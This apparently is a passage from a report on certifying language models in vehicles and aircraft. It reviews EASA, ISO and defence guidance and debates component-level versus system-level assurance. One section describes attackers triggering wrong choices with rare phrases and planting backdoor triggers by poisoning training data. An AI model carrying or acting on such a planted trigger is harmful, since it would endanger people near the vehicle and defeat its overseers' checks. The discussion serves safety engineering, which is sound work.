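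The draft covers only "artificial narrow intelligence" (systems for specific jobs in defined contexts) and describes artificial general intelligence as beyond what anyone can currently certify. A language model can do many kinds of tasks, so its inclusion suggests that EASA judges a model by the job it is given. The twenty-task design would fit that reading well. According to mefby, EASA also treats the declared operating conditions as a "proxy" for tracing behaviour to requirements. A team could declare the languages, radio quality and operators for the twenty-task design, but declaring the conditions for a planner that reads incoming messages would be much harder.

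In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) lists language models among the emerging technologies still under discussion. It suggests that authorities ask applicants what a system should *not* be used for, which is also a good question for the supplier of a general-purpose model. It also says that a tool may need no qualification of its own if an engineer fully and independently checks its output, but does need it if a safety-related activity relies on the output unchecked. Airbus could presumably use a language model for documentation, with engineers checking the output, much sooner than for advice to pilots in flight.

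ISO/PAS 8800 leaves a similar gap for language models in cars. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) lists another standard, ISO 22440, which is in preparation and has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The appendix may help carmakers who use language models in development, but a model that steers the car raises different questions.

In US defence, Kapusta and colleagues list "generative AI bounding strategies" among the extra documents that a programme may need, but do not describe one. Their framework also requires a programme to define the system's scope and foreseeable misuse. This is manageable for a system limited to twenty tasks, but for an unrestricted planner that can run programs, the list of foreseeable misuses has no obvious end. The UK's Military Aviation Authority wants early applications to use fixed models in a defined domain. A frozen task selector could meet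 those conditions, but a rented planner could not.

### Whether breadth defeats component-level assurance

Some engineers would treat a frozen model in a narrow role as an ordinary learned component. The twenty-task design supports this view. The team can store the weights and the prompt, test the model on realistic orders, and repeat the tests after any change. The model's other abilities, such as translating Polish, are irrelevant if its port can output only the twenty tasks and a request to repeat the order. A pedestrian detector's weights are also unreadable, but engineers still draw it as a block.

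Others hold that no amount of testing in one role can show what such a model will do, because its behaviour was never designed for that role. Suppose one order in a million contains a phrase that makes the model choose the wrong task. A test of 3,000 orders would miss the phrase 99.7% of the time. The fault hardly matters in normal use, but an attacker who discovers the phrase can trigger it at will. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that someone can also plant such triggers by corrupting the training data, which the buyer cannot inspect.

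This second view seems right about error rates, and giving the model a narrow role limits the damage without removing the problem. If the vehicle stays safe whichever task the model picks, the attacker's phrase can waste a delivery but cannot make the vehicle hit anyone. The model's breadth makes component-level assurance unworkable when the safety argument depends on the model choosing well, as it does for the free planner and for SimLingo. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* therefore proposes moving the main argument from the model to the system around it, although its agenda still lists combining different kinds of evidence as a research problem.

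The vehicle also may not need a general-purpose model for twenty tasks. A small network trained on a few thousand recorded orders might do nearly as well, and reviewers could inspect every training example. The large model's advantage is that it can handle phrasing nobody recorded. A team should measure that advantage before accepting the extra uncertainty, as Boniol and colleagues do in asking whether a collision-avoidance table needs a neural network.

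Narrow roles also tend to grow. Once a language model is on board, someone will want it to search the map, and then to chain tasks so that the operator can give one order instead of three. Chaining is a bigger change than it looks, because 20 tasks allow 20³ = 8,000 sequences of three, and a task that is safe alone may be unsafe after another. In the system model, the output port would now carry a list of tasks instead of one. That change should mark every contract that relies on the port as suspect, including the argument that each task is safe whenever the model picks it.
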